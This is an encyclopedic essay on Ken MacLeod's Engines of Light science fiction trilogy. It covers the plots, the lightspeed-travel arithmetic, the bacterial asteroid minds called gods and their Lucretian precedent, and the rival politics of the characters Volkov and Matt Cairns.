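# Ken MacLeod's Engines of Light trilogy and its gods

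## What happens in the three novels, and who moved humans across the galaxy?

Engines of Light is a science fiction trilogy by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod: *Cosmonaut Keep* (2000), *Dark Light* (2001) and *Engine City* (2002). Most of the story takes place in the Second Sphere, a region about 200 light-years across on the far side of the galaxy from Earth, where humans live alongside other species whose ancestors also came from Earth. Immense minds that people call gods live in the asteroids and comets there and around other stars. These minds arise naturally from networks of evolved bacteria.

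The saurs and the krakens brought humans across the galaxy; the gods transported no one. Saurs are intelligent, long-lived descendants of small dinosaurs, and krakens are intelligent giant squid, so both are native to Earth. Summaries of the trilogy often credit the gods instead. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Dark Light*, describes "godlike alien Powers Above" settling the various species on their new worlds, and the publisher's description of the same novel is similar. Jo Walton's *Unravelling the universe* (2010) follows the novels in crediting the krakens and saurs.

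MacLeod was born on the Isle of Lewis in 1954. He took a zoology degree at Glasgow in 1976, according to Locus magazine's *Ken MacLeod* (2000), and later worked as a computer programmer. He was a Trotskyist before he joined the Communist Party in the mid-1980s, "at exactly the wrong time", as he told The Herald. His first four novels, the Fall Revolution sequence, had already made his name as a writer of political argument in fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *MacLeod, Ken* places the new trilogy closer to space opera, science fiction about large-scale adventure among the stars.

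### The story up to the last act

*Cosmonaut Keep* tells two stories in alternate chapters. One begins in 2044 in Scotland, which is precariously independent within a European Union controlled by a communist Russia. Matt Cairns is a programmer in Edinburgh. His American girlfriend, Jadey Ericson, works for US intelligence and gets hold of a disk about a secret European Space Agency station on an asteroid. Scientists at the station have been talking with the gods who live there, and have received codes that break any encryption and plans for a space drive. According to Kirkus Reviews, one European faction presses for a pre-emptive war on the United States, and the scientists respond by declaring independence. Matt meanwhile flees to the United States and from there into space. His half of the book ends when he switches on the alien engine.

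The other half takes place on Mingulay, a planet of the Second Sphere, more than two centuries after the ship Bright Star arrived there from Earth. Its crew, the cosmonauts, were the first humans to reach the Second Sphere in their own ship. They are very long-lived because of treatments they had on Earth. Their descendants, the Cosmonaut Families, are prominent on Mingulay, but the ship has stayed in orbit because its navigation computers have decayed and nobody can navigate it without them.

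Gregor Cairns, a young marine biologist descended from Matt, belongs to a family that has been trying for generations to recover the mathematics. With his colleague Elizabeth Harkness and a saur called Salasso, he dissects squid and maps their nervous systems. Gregor sees that the map of the squid's nerves fits the data structures of the navigation problem, and concludes that the solution needs a mind built like a squid's. A simulation of the bare architecture is enough, so he does not need a living kraken. Joshua Glenn (2025), in *SEMIOPUNK (33)*, quotes his astonished remark that "it's like they were made for each other." The two halves of the novel join because Matt, whom Gregor knows as an ancestor, is still alive.

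In *Dark Light*, Matt, Gregor, Elizabeth, Salasso and another of the original cosmonauts, Grigory Volkov, take the Bright Star to the nearby planet Croatan. Their declared purpose is to open a trade that humans control. They have left most of the ship in orbit around Mingulay and travel in a fifty-metre assembly of modules and walk-tubes, with the drive, some laboratory equipment and a hold full of Mingulayan goods. Salasso, who is still learning to fly it, comes down over an inhabited valley and nearly kills a hang-glider pilot. The port authority at Rawliston, Croatan's largest city, impounds the ship, and the crew become involved in the city's politics as they work to get it released.

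Their undeclared purpose is to ask the gods why so many species from Earth are in the Second Sphere. Humans disagree among themselves about whether anyone should ask this, and so do saurs. According to Mark Olson's review of *Dark Light*, the key discovery is that the gods are divided, sometimes violently, and may be planning to use the planet-born species as pawns. The cosmonauts also learn from a dying god that they should expect an invasion by the octopods, furry, eight-limbed aliens with whom the gods have an old war.

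In *Engine City*, the cosmonauts disagree about how to respond to this warning. Volkov goes to Nova Babylonia, the ancient centre of human civilisation in the Second Sphere, on the planet Nova Terra. He takes power and directs the city to build space defences that can destroy any approaching fleet. The novel then skips ahead several decades, to a dictatorship called the Republic of New Babylon. Matt and his companions search for the octopods instead, and find them first.

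The octopods, whom the humans now call Multipliers, are friendly. They can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule, which removes the need for factories and most trade. Their tiny offspring can also enter a human body and rewrite its genes, which stops the person ageing and gives them part of the Multipliers' inherited memory. According to the Kirkus review of *Engine City*, the partnership between the two species produces a new civilisation, the Bright Star Cultures. Matt, who has spent two centuries trying to get humans into space on their own terms, now proposes to lead the invasion that Volkov has armed Nova Babylonia to resist. Hachette UK's summary of the novel ends here, with the defences ready and Matt on his way.

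### How the Second Sphere filled up

The removals began about 65 million years ago, in the age of the dinosaurs. The octopods gave space travel to the krakens and the saurs, who then settled the far side of the galaxy. They took other animals as well. The Cosmonaut Families display the heads and hides of dinosaurs they have shot, along with the light artillery they used, in the great hall of the castle that gives *Cosmonaut Keep* its title. On Croatan, wing-lizards fly over the mountains and rabbits live on the slopes.

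Much later the ships began to bring hominids. Two kinds besides modern humans survive in the Second Sphere, the gigants and the pithkies. Walton thinks they are two kinds of australopithecine, small-brained relatives of humans that died out more than a million years ago. The names might equally refer to Gigantopithecus, a giant ape, and Pithecanthropus, an old name for *Homo erectus*. Olson's review of *Engine City* says only that the abductions have gone on for at least a hundred thousand years. If Walton is right, they have gone on for at least a million.

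Stone Age bands, farmers, Babylonians and lost legions arrived after the hominids. Societies from several of these periods survive side by side on Croatan. The people of its Great Vale still work in stone, bone and silk. Their legends go back to the "Cold Lands", their name for Earth, which suggests their ancestors left during an ice age. Rawliston, a few hours away by balloon or glider, has motor traffic and Christian councils. It stands on a continent called New Virginia. The names recall the English colonists who disappeared from Roanoke Island around 1590, leaving the word "Croatoan" carved on a post.

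Saurs collected the humans. They have hairless heads, huge black eyes, tiny mouths and thin grey bodies, and they fly small disc-shaped craft called gravity skiffs. They are the aliens of twentieth-century UFO stories, and the skiffs are the saucers. Matt grew up with that image, and after two hundred years among saurs his hair still rises at the sight of Salasso. He has to remind himself that Salasso is not an alien, since saurs and humans share an ancestor, an unremarkable vertebrate from before the Triassic. Why the saurs around Earth took people is much less clear. In Walton's account, those living in the Second Sphere claim not to know what their counterparts near Earth were up to. This is at least plausible, because an instruction from the Second Sphere would have taken about 100,000 years to reach them.

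The species of the Second Sphere divide the labour between them. Krakens navigate the starships, which are hundreds of metres long. Saurs build the ships for them and ferry passengers and goods between ship and ground in the skiffs. Humans trade, and merchant families such as the de Tenebres travel from planet to planet on the krakens' ships. People commonly call a ship by the name of the family aboard, which Matt, in *Dark Light*, thinks makes as much sense as naming an ocean liner after some of its rats. The arrangement is peaceful and has lasted for thousands of years, but humans can go only where the krakens choose to take them. That is why solving the navigation problem matters so much to Gregor's family.

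### The arithmetic of the lightspeed drive

The story's timing follows from the lightspeed drive, which moves a ship at exactly the speed of light. A journey of ten light-years takes ten years for an observer at either end, but no time for the people aboard.

This extends ordinary relativity, in which a moving clock runs slow. If a ship covers a distance D at speed v, the time that passes on board is (D/v) × √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At 99.99 per cent of the speed of light, a voyage of 100,000 light-years would take the crew about 1,400 years. The time on board shrinks towards zero as v approaches c, and at c it is zero. An object with mass cannot reach c, because the energy required grows without limit. MacLeod told Locus that he was sure his "magic engine" was impossible, though he thought relativity did not totally rule it out.

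Even the short trip from Mingulay to Croatan takes about five years for people at home. Anyone who goes there and comes straight back ages by a few hours but misses ten years at home. So little time passes for Matt on the way that he doesn't need a shave when he arrives over Croatan.

The voyage from Earth has the same structure with a far bigger number. Earth is about 100,000 light-years away. The Bright Star left in 2049 and therefore arrived around the year 102,049 by Earth's calendar, with its crew no older than when they set out. (Kirkus Reviews put Mingulay only 12,000 light-years from Earth when it covered the first book. That contradicts the novels, and it would leave the ship well short of the galaxy's centre, let alone the far side. Its notices of the two sequels have the larger figure.)

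Lightspeed travel separates Volkov's age from the time since his birth. He was born in 2018 and was 31 when the ship left. He did not age during the crossing, and about 209 years of living in the Second Sphere bring him to 240. But he was born more than a hundred thousand years ago, and each further journey at lightspeed widens the gap. Matt ignores the problem, and for him the present is always "2049 plus however many years he lives".

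The drive also fixes the order in which people arrive. All the ships travel at the same speed, so a group that left Earth a thousand years before another reaches the same planet a thousand years earlier. The table gives the results for four departures. The second row assumes Glenn's figure of three thousand years for the age of Nova Babylonia's civilisation, and the third assumes that Croatan's founders were the Roanoke colonists.

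| Departure from Earth | Arrival, by Earth's calendar | Lead over the Bright Star |
|---|---|---|
| about 98,000 BC | about AD 2000 | about 100,000 years |
| about 700 BC | about AD 99,300 | about 2,750 years |
| about AD 1590 | about AD 101,590 | about 460 years |
| AD 2049 (the Bright Star) | about AD 102,049 | none |

The third row can be checked against the text of *Dark Light*, which opens rather more than two centuries after the Bright Star's arrival. Adding 460 years means Rawliston should be about 700 years old, and the novel's first page describes it as seven centuries old. The order is a little looser between planets, since the Second Sphere is 200 light-years across and some worlds are nearer to Earth than others.

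One result is so odd that Matt has trouble keeping it in mind. He wonders why the radio telescopes of his youth never picked up broadcasts from the Second Sphere, then remembers that there were none yet. In 2049 the Babylonians and the legions were still on their way, and quite possibly so were the first humans the saurs ever took. The human civilisation he joins on the far side of the galaxy is made up of people from his past, though it began only after 2049.

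### Where the premise came from

In an interview with Jerome Winter, *Turbulent Years Ahead* (2014), MacLeod traced all this to two sources. The first was Chris Boyce (1943–1999), a Scottish science fiction writer and newspaper research librarian who had speculated that an extraterrestrial presence might already be lurking in the asteroid belt. MacLeod's asteroid-dwelling gods come from this idea. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Boyce, Chris* lists among his books *Extraterrestrial Encounter* (1979), a non-fiction inquiry into alien life and the search for it.

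The idea for the saurs and krakens came from a pub lunch in 1980, when MacLeod and the novelist Iain Banks, a friend since their schooldays in Greenock, tried to find vaguely plausible explanations for as much UFO lore as they could. They reasoned that the little grey aliens look too much like us to be aliens, so they must have evolved on Earth, most likely from a small two-legged dinosaur. No such dinosaur appears in the fossil record, so somebody must have taken it away. UFO witnesses also describe enormous cigar-shaped motherships. They decided that these are large because their pilots are giant squid, which need huge aquaria, and that the flashing lights on the hull are how the squid talk, like the colour changes in a squid's skin. Somebody must also have raised the squid to intelligence, and at that point the two friends added real aliens to the story.

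Twenty years later MacLeod wanted a setting for any number of loosely related stories, like those of Banks's Culture novels and Lois McMaster Bujold's Vorkosigan series, and he built it from that conversation. He had a long series in mind, but he told Winter that by the third book he had grown self-conscious about the "inherent ridiculousness of the premise", and he ended it there.

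## What are the gods, and how indifferent are they?

MacLeod gives his fullest account of the gods in the prologue of *Engine City*, two novels after readers first meet them. The account begins with bacteria and centers on the god in an asteroid called 10049 Lora, whose much later dealings with the European scientists set off the plot of *Cosmonaut Keep*.

### From bacteria to a god

The bacteria get their energy from tiny differences in temperature, in places too cold for almost any organism on Earth to stay active. Kirkus Reviews calls them nanobacteria, a word for supposed cells far smaller than ordinary ones. Such cells were in the news in the late 1990s. In 1996 a NASA team reported possible fossils of about that size in a meteorite from Mars, a finding most specialists no longer accept.

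Heat flowing from a warmer place to a cooler one can do work, as it does in a steam engine, so a temperature difference can keep something alive. Any engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − C/H of the heat into work, where H and C are the warmer and cooler temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 200 kelvin (about −73 °C) and 199.9 kelvin, that fraction is one part in two thousand. A creature living on such a small temperature difference would be strongly affected by even a little stray heat.

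An asteroid whose orbit drifts may fall towards the Sun or hit something, killing everything inside it. Some bacteria then link up into networks that can steady their asteroid's orbit. Those asteroids last longer, so natural selection favours the networks. Real physics would allow this. An asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives off the heat unevenly, which pushes it very slightly. This is called the Yarkovsky effect, and it shifts the orbit of Bennu, an asteroid half a kilometre wide, by about 284 metres a year. A colony that controlled where its asteroid gave off heat could steer it, given enough time. The colony would also have to track the asteroid's position and predict its path, so being able to think would be an advantage.

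Dead asteroids alone are not enough to improve steering over the generations. The well-steered asteroids must also leave descendants, so their bacteria have to reach other rocks. Collisions could throw them there. Olson notes that the comet clouds of neighbouring stars overlap, which would let the bacteria cross from one star to the next. MacLeod had read the classic warning against careless arguments of this kind, Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which attacks the idea that traits evolve for the good of the group. In *Response* (2015), an essay about his own novels, he lists it among the books that "haunt" his first novel.

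By the end of the process, one asteroid holds trillions of small minds, which together make up the god. Unlike the neurons in a human brain, of which there are about 86 billion, each of these minds is an individual that thinks. Olson calls them hyper-intelligent individuals who are somehow also a single being. In his review of *Engine City*, he instead treats each colony as a god and puts billions of gods in a single comet. He estimates that gods make up 99.999 per cent of the intelligent life in the universe.

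A larger mind, a solar god, exists above the gods of the separate asteroids. If it is made up of gods as each god is made up of bacteria, distance must make it slow. Light crosses a thirty-kilometre asteroid in a ten-thousandth of a second, but it takes about 45 minutes to cross the asteroid belt from one side of the Sun to the other, and more than a year to come in from the outermost comets. A single god could decide and act long before a question reached its distant neighbours.

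The prologue of *Cosmonaut Keep* shows the inside of an asteroid before the reader can know what it is. MacLeod writes it as a guided tour in which "you" slide down a dark corridor and come out into a cavern miles long. The inhabitants find it bright, but it would be dim to human eyes, so the visitor sees it through their instruments, in colours that humans and aliens have worked out together. The visitor sees a green expanse full of tiny, lively, brilliantly coloured shapes. It looks like a rainforest or a coral reef and then, from closer, like a city from the air or the surface of a silicon chip. MacLeod explains that the natural and the artificial no longer differ there. Glenn calls the passage psychedelic and the world it describes "utterly alien".

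### Why readers take the gods for machines

Olson at first got the nature of the gods wrong. His review of *Cosmonaut Keep* ranks the species of the Second Sphere, from lowest to highest, as humans, saurs, krakens and gods, who "appear to be high intelligences living in software worlds". His review of *Dark Light* describes the gods as something like colonies of bacteria and says readers learned this in *Cosmonaut Keep*. A July 2001 review on Simon's Book Blog does identify the gods as colonies of bacteria, but still describes the colonies as "incredibly powerful computers".

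The mistake is easy to make because in the first novel humans mostly meet the gods through computers. The gods can hack human machines, and Matt receives their codes and plans on a disk. The maze of corridors "all alike" in the opening tour is a joking reference to *Colossal Cave Adventure*, a 1970s text game. Many of the first readers had also just finished MacLeod's earlier novels, in which the superhuman minds do run on machines.

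The Simon's Book Blog version is defensible as a description of what the gods do, but it misleads about where they came from. The gods process information on an enormous scale, and if a brain counts as a computer, so does a god. But a computer is made for a purpose, and a posthuman, a being that began as human or that humans made, shares human history. Nobody made the gods, and their wants come from their own long evolution in the cold, so humans dealing with them cannot appeal to an original purpose or a shared past.

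### What the gods want

The gods want quiet. David Langford, a British critic whose reviews appear on the fanzine Plokta's website, calls them "vast, cool and irritable" and gives their "first and last commandment" as "do not disturb us". Prometheus Unbound's *Cosmonaut Keep by Ken MacLeod* phrases this as "Leave us alone!" Langford explains that the noise of radio broadcasts and space exploration bothers them.

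The gods' biology gives them good reason to object to human intrusion. In the opening tour, MacLeod writes that even the most delicate human probe would seem to the inhabitants like a gigantic spaceship hovering over a city on rocket jets and sweeping it with unbearable searchlights. Mining would be much worse. A great many asteroids are inhabited in these novels, though human plans for space often start with them because they are rich in metal and ice and assumed to be empty.

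According to Langford, the gods regard the old science fiction dream of unlimited human expansion in space as the exact equivalent of floods of e-mail spam polluting a tranquil galactic network. Spam takes its sender almost no effort, burdens everyone else, and continues until somebody blocks it. A species that spreads from rock to rock, building copies of its own society on each, looks much the same to those who already live there. This expansion is also fast to beings that plan in geological time. If the number of settled asteroids doubled every century, one settlement would become more than a million in two thousand years.

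Peter Tillman's Goodreads review *Another fine thinking human's space opera* (2021) treats *Cosmonaut Keep* as an answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens in a galaxy that has had plenty of time to produce them. The answer is that the gods enforce the silence. Tillman adds that they care about due process roughly as much as a person who sprays insecticide on an anthill.

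### What they do when disturbed

Tillman's anthill shows the problem with calling the gods indifferent. Someone who sprays ants cares what the ants are doing, even though they may not care what happens to the ants. The gods likewise care a great deal about what their neighbours do. It is harder to tell whether the gods care what happens to those neighbours, and the evidence begins with the dinosaurs.

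Late in the Cretaceous, the last age of the dinosaurs, the octopods came to Earth and built a city. The gods steered an asteroid onto it. Any god that can control its own orbit can also use an asteroid as a weapon, because hitting a planet takes the same skill and, if planned far enough ahead, little force. Changing an asteroid's speed by less than a millimetre per second will, after a century, have moved it off its expected course by about the radius of the Earth.

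The impact ended the Cretaceous. The real asteroid, which struck what is now Mexico, was roughly ten kilometres wide and released tens of millions of megatons of energy, and about three quarters of all species died out. In MacLeod's version the target was one city, and the result appals the gods. They can predict an orbit over centuries, but they evidently failed to foresee what an impact would do to a living planet. Perhaps they knew very little about life on planetary surfaces, which hardly exists beyond Earth.

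Being appalled takes some concern for the victims, or at least for one's own conduct, so the gods are not wholly indifferent even to what happens to others. The catastrophe matters from the first volume, *Cosmonaut Keep*. In *Unravelling the universe*, Walton lists "guilt about the dinosaur-killer" among the things its readers will meet. Olson's review of *Engine City* calls the octopods "dinosaur-killer aliens", but that name belongs to the gods, who were aiming at the octopods.

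About 65 million years later, humans become the noisy neighbours. The god in 10049 Lora learns a good deal about them by reading the Internet, then leaks the lightspeed drive. To the people at the station this looks like generosity, and the cosmonauts go on thinking well of the gods for two centuries. Olson says they discover only in *Dark Light* that the gods are less benevolent than they had assumed. According to the prologue of *Engine City*, the god regards humans and octopods as two kinds of "vermin" and releases the drive so that both will stop troubling it.

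Langford says the gods' general policy is to play intelligent species off against one another to keep the noise down. The leak fits that policy because it puts humans on the far side of the galaxy, where they can expect to meet the octopods. It is also much gentler than an asteroid strike, since Earth keeps its oceans and animals. The god may have learned a lesson from the Cretaceous, or may simply have found an easier method. Either way, people in the Second Sphere bear the consequences, though they have done nothing to annoy the gods of the solar system.

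The god in 10049 Lora has studied humans closely enough to know what they would do with a space drive, and it has given them what they most wanted. "Indifferent" describes this god fairly well in the sense that it does not value human lives much. But the word would be wrong about both the Cretaceous and the drive if it meant ignoring humans and leaving them alone.

### Gods who disagree

In *Dark Light*, the crew learn that the gods are divided over this policy. According to the publisher's description, the galaxy's most powerful intelligences have "profound differences of opinion" over what to do about surface life. The description also gives them a wider range of habitats, from the comets at the edge of a star system to the magma beneath a planet's crust, so some may live directly beneath the people they disagree about.

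The gods are more dangerous because they disagree. If they all wanted only quiet, a planet-born species could hope to be safe by keeping the commandment. But if Olson is right that the gods may use it as a pawn, it is at risk however quietly it behaves. The Publishers Weekly review of *Dark Light* goes further, saying that the planetary species learn they are "little more than playthings". That exaggerates a little, since the gods show no sign of being amused by them. A god also gave the cosmonauts their warning about the octopods, so they have to ask whose side that god was on and what it hoped they would do.

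Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (65)*, presents the gods' disagreement as something close to a split between two parties. In his summary, some gods organise the bombardment of Earth, and others create the Second Sphere and fill it with kidnapped species. This credits the gods with journeys that the saurs and krakens made. Glenn also writes that the saurs saved humanity's primitive ancestors from the impact, though the only ancestors humans had at the time were small mammals.

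Shortly before the trilogy appeared, MacLeod learned how it feels to be a pawn. "You think you're a player, and you find you're being played," he writes in his 2015 essay. As a young Trotskyist, he had travelled in a van with a secret compartment that Jan Kavan, an exiled Czech dissident, used to smuggle books and printing machines into Czechoslovakia. In October 1999 he was watching the BBC series *The Spying Game* when it traced some of Kavan's support to American sources, including a supplier of books that the CIA had funded.

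MacLeod tells the story to explain a later novel, *The Restoration Game*, and does not connect it with the gods. But he says the discovery changed how he wrote about Trotskyists in every novel from then on, and *Dark Light* is one of them. Matt's position is similar to MacLeod's in the van. Matt believed he was carrying secrets out of Europe and then flying an alien engine for human purposes, while a god had its own reasons for letting the engine go.

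### The gods of Lucretius

The trilogy's gods have a well-known precedent in the teaching of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, which the Roman poet Lucretius set out in the first century BC in his long poem *On the Nature of Things*. The poem is the fullest surviving source for Epicurean physics and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lucretius*, a faithful one. It describes everything, including the gods, as made of atoms and empty space.

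As a young Trotskyist in the 1970s, MacLeod began a modern verse version of the poem. He never finished it, but Glenn reports that a couplet survives as the epigraph to *Dark Light*. In it, MacLeod tells the reader not to fear that philosophy is impious, because "Superstition's more likely to lead folk astray". The lines correspond to an early passage, just before Lucretius describes Agamemnon sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia to get a fair wind for his fleet. They suit a novel whose heroes set out to question the gods while many of their neighbours think it wrong to ask.

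The epigraph shows that MacLeod had Lucretius in mind, but it is about superstition, not how gods live. The comparison between MacLeod's gods and those of Lucretius comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi's *On the Nature of Things Humanity Was Not Meant to Know* (2015). This self-described "scholastic joke" about Lucretius and the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft mentions "Ken MacLeod's cometary Lucretian deities" only in passing. Shalizi sums up the gods of Lucretius as powerful extraterrestrials who live in the spaces between worlds and don't particularly care about humanity.

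The likeness goes a long way. Both kinds of god are natural beings made of ordinary matter. Neither kind created the world, and both prize tranquillity above everything. Even the address is close. An Epicurean "world" is an earth together with the sky and stars around it, so the nearest modern equivalent of the space between worlds is the region where the comet clouds of neighbouring stars meet. (Scholars dispute whether Epicurus thought of the gods as living bodies or as ideals that human minds construct. The comparison needs living bodies.)

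MacLeod's gods and the Epicurean gods differ in whether anything can disturb them. Epicurus argued that a perfectly happy being has no troubles of its own and makes none for anyone else, so it feels neither anger nor gratitude. Lucretius concluded that the gods never punish or reward, that storms and plagues have natural causes, and that people can stop being afraid. He asked what human thanks could offer beings who already have all they need.

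MacLeod's gods want the same peace but cannot count on having it, because a radio transmitter or a mining ship can disturb it. This vulnerability makes them irritable, and they act to restore the quiet. Lucretius's argument therefore fails for them at its first step. People in the Second Sphere can follow his advice to study nature instead of trusting superstition, but they learn that they have good reason to fear the gods.

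## What politics do humans make under the gods?

The gods want quiet but do not govern anybody. People who keep quiet can arrange their own affairs, and they do so very differently from one planet to the next. Two of the cosmonauts, Grigory Volkov and Matt Cairns, try to change the societies they find. Both come from the same communist Europe but drew opposite conclusions from it.

### Communist Europe and the mutiny

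By the 2040s Russia has become communist again and conquered the European Union. MacLeod told Locus that this Europe, facing a capitalist America, was "almost a satire". As Walton notes in *Unravelling the universe*, almost everyone has got used to living in it. People still go to the pub, and anyone who can work with old MS-DOS code will always have a job. The exception is England, which MacLeod calls the Former UK, or FUK. Americans help to organise a resistance there.

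The first chapter of *Engine City* supports Walton's reading of the setting over that of a commenter on the article, who took it for an alternate history in which a milder Soviet Union won the Cold War. Volkov, rehearsing his life story in front of a shaving mirror, says he was born in 2018 in Kharkov, in the Russian Federation, so the Soviet Union had already fallen. (The real Kharkov, now called Kharkiv, is in Ukraine.) He fought as a conscript in the Ural Caspian Oil War and marched into Marseilles with the first troops to arrive. He became a European Union cosmonaut in 2040 and three years later was the first human to land on Venus. The communist state that Matt had to flee gave Volkov his career and made him a hero.

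Volkov volunteers in 2046 for the Marshal Titov, the European station on the asteroid 10049 Lora. The scientists there mutiny against the European faction that wants to strike America first, but they have little time to work out how an independent asteroid should govern itself. In 2049 the station, renamed the Bright Star, leaves for the Second Sphere.

### Rawliston and the sky people

On Croatan, neighbourhood assemblies run the city of Rawliston, which has no parliament. Olson calls this "pure democracy" and thinks MacLeod portrays the city's politics well and honestly. William H. Stoddard, another commenter under Walton's article, singles out a "splendid rant about elections and democracy" by a character called Gail Frethorne, and admires how it makes the familiar look strange. Suspicion of elections goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought that choosing officials by lot was democratic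 and that electing them was oligarchic, because elections favour the prominent.

Kirkus Reviews describes Rawliston's people as capitalist Christians and its Port Authority as arrogant. The assemblies evidently coexist with private wealth and at least one official body strong enough to seize a starship.

The sky people of the Great Vale organise themselves by gender, with men doing all the outdoor work and women all the indoor work. But a person's work determines their gender, so a few of the "men" are female and a few of the "women" are male. Visitors have to fit in too. In *And This, Too, Is a Romance*, Mendlesohn (2015) describes Matt in a silk shalwar kameez, taking a woman's role, while Gail counts as a man because of her place in society, not because of her jeans and checked shirt. Mendlesohn relates the custom to the "berdache" tradition. Anthropologists once used this word, now widely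 considered offensive, for people in some Native American societies who took on the social role of the other sex.

MacLeod shows the sky people's gender system through Stone, who is male and heterosexual but refuses to become what his people recognise as a man. His refusal concerns the work he will do and the place he will hold, not whom he desires. The Vale is less strict than most human societies about who may be a woman, but stricter about what a woman may do. Glenn thinks Stone is the most memorable character in *Dark Light*. *Significantly weaker than Cosmonaut Keep* (2007), a blog review of the novel, finds both Stone and the Christians of Rawliston much less compelling than the people of the first book.

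### Volkov's Party and Matt's anarchism

After speaking to the gods, Volkov and Matt return to Croatan expecting the octopods to invade, and both try to steer the planet's politics to prepare for it. The same blog reviewer finds it ironic that they respond to learning that the gods are playing a Great Game with the planet-born species by playing one of their own with the people of Croatan.

Volkov begins by founding a local branch of the Party. Mendlesohn explains that Volkov is still following Marx's template, in which state socialism grows out of capitalism. For Marx, capitalism builds the industry that socialism will need and creates the working class that will take it over. Croatan has had little of this history, so Volkov means to speed it up. He plans for a disciplined party to organise the discontented and take the state, which will then build the industry and weapons to fight the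 octopods. He does not get that far on Croatan, but he later tries again on a bigger planet.

Matt prefers small-scale anarchism, with power spread among many local groups. Rawliston already comes close to this, and a party that captured its assemblies would destroy what he values in it. But he is also drawn to Volkov's way. At the first hints of a revolutionary situation, according to Mendlesohn, he feels an "acute pang of nostalgia", which he knows is unhealthy.

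Olson writes that Volkov starts his revolution "more-or-less out of sheer force of habit". An exasperated reader on LibraryThing asks whether he must cause one in every society he meets, "even happy, functional ones". The complaint fits Volkov's character, and MacLeod, by then less forgiving of his old Trotskyist comrades, probably intended that reaction, though Volkov is an orthodox communist rather than a Trotskyist. It is less fair to the plot, because Volkov has been warned of a real fleet and a city of neighbourhood assemblies might well struggle to build a defence against it, even if the emergency calls for exactly what he would have done anyway.

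Lydia de Tenebre, a daughter of one of the merchant families, makes a stronger objection. She insists that we do right by people who may live later by doing right by people alive now, and she concludes that "what you've tried to do is wrong". Her way of life gives this objection more force than it would have on Earth. A trading voyage lasts two to four centuries by planetary time but only a few years for the traders, so Lydia will meet the future people for whose sake a revolutionary asks the living to suffer.

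Readers are sharply divided over the politics. Kirkus found *Dark Light* "a little too relentlessly political to suit all tastes", and the exasperated LibraryThing reader could not care about the competing ideologies. The blog reviewer thought the plot weak but found the two men's manoeuvres "absolutely fascinating" for anyone interested in the politics of the left. The review page *Books* praised MacLeod's light touch with deep political and moral questions.

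### Nova Babylonia before Volkov

Volkov's next target is the most contented society in the trilogy. Nova Babylonia has been a republic since ancient times. Its patricians debate politely and congratulate themselves on knowing about Earth's terrible mistakes and having avoided them. People are free to emigrate, but hardly any do. Even the wildernesses are planned. MacLeod says "all classes of its people were content", and nothing in the rest of the first chapter contradicts him.

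This peace depends on the saurs. People ask them to settle disputes because they are older and wiser, and the saurs step in when a dispute threatens to get out of hand because they are also more powerful. In effect, the republic governs itself on all but the most important questions. The saurs live mainly on their own continent, where they grow much of what they manufacture, and few live permanently among the humans except around the hospitals and health services. They rarely have to use force, because they also provide the medicine and the advanced goods and fly everyone between ship and ground.

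Volkov sees the hospitals as a possible problem, because he plans to win over the city by offering its people long life. In his rehearsed speech he calls it "the secret of immortality", though he knows he has only longevity to offer. He expects the scholars of the Academy to welcome him as a prodigy. Instead, as a reader on Bookrastinating recounts, they argue with him about how to find the secret. Volkov wants experiments, while they want to reason it out and search the archives. The chapter's title, "The Advancement of Learning", comes from a 1605 book by Francis Bacon, who argued against scholars of this kind.

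The dispute helps explain why Volkov despises such a pleasant place. Olson points out that the trading civilisation never had a scientific revolution, so it uses advanced goods it does not understand. If the saurs left, the city could not replace what they supply. That is a serious weakness even if no invader arrives, and readers who dislike Volkov can still see that he is right about it.

### The Regime and the republic that followed

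After Volkov takes power, his government, the Modern Regime, arms its space defences with nuclear weapons. MacLeod leaves most of this out, which Olson thinks is for the best. The story leaves Volkov when he has just landed and is frustrated with the city's backwardness. It resumes with new characters in the Republic of New Babylon, twenty years after his death.

According to the blurb of the 2003 Orbit paperback, the once contented city is now corrupt and in decline, the Regime has fallen, and the invaders it prepared for never came. Volkov had set out to unite the planet against an outside enemy, but his revolution left it divided. The rest of Nova Babylonia has split into separate nation-states, according to *Disappointing conclusion to a flawed trilogy* (2007), by the blogger who reviewed *Dark Light*.

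Olson wanted to see more of New Babylon. He particularly enjoys its military headquarters, which everyone calls "the Ninth" as Americans say "the Pentagon". The name is probably a joke about the Ninth Legion, the Roman unit whose disappearance inspired Rosemary Sutcliff's *The Eagle of the Ninth* (1954) and which could have founded an army in the Second Sphere.

Volkov lasts longer in the Kirkus Reviews summary of *Engine City*, where he blasts an unsuspecting octopod fleet and then prepares for a showdown with Matt. Olson's version fits the blurb better, but in both accounts Volkov's weapons are aimed at visitors who have not attacked anyone. The gods wanted humans and octopods to destroy each other, so the defences he built against the octopods serve the gods' plans. The SFBook review of *Engine City* asks whether he was building the right system for the right enemy, and reads the novel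 as being about how many people may get hurt when somebody tries to direct change. The reviewer grows tired of a theme he sums up as "progress is bad", but grants that MacLeod also makes the case against stasis.

### The invasion

The octopods, now called Multipliers, have already reached Mingulay. Gregor Cairns and Elizabeth Harkness find the first evidence of them in the planet's remote southern hemisphere. An adult Multiplier consists of smaller copies of itself, which can break off and grow into adults or enter human bodies. Matt now wants to bring the Bright Star Cultures, the civilisation the two species share, to New Babylon.

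He cannot do it by force without setting off the war the gods hoped for, so his side invades mainly by playing tricks. In a speech quoted by LibraryThing readers, the speaker reminds his listeners that only two Multiplier skiffs visited their own system in the years before they left, yet everyone there believed they were under constant surveillance. People made up ten incidents for every real one, he says. He proposes to do the same to New Babylon and calls it "guerrilla ontology", a phrase associated with Robert Anton Wilson, an American novelist who liked to leave readers unsure what was real.

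This reverses the UFO stories from which MacLeod built the trilogy, where ordinary people see lights in the sky and nobody believes them. Here humans fly the saucers and haunt other humans with them, which explains the title of the novel's second part, "The Human as Alien". The method suits an anarchist because Matt needs no party and does not have to capture the state, only to make its subjects doubt what it tells them. But he does not ask their permission, so Lydia's objection to deciding other people's future for them applies to him as well as to Volkov.

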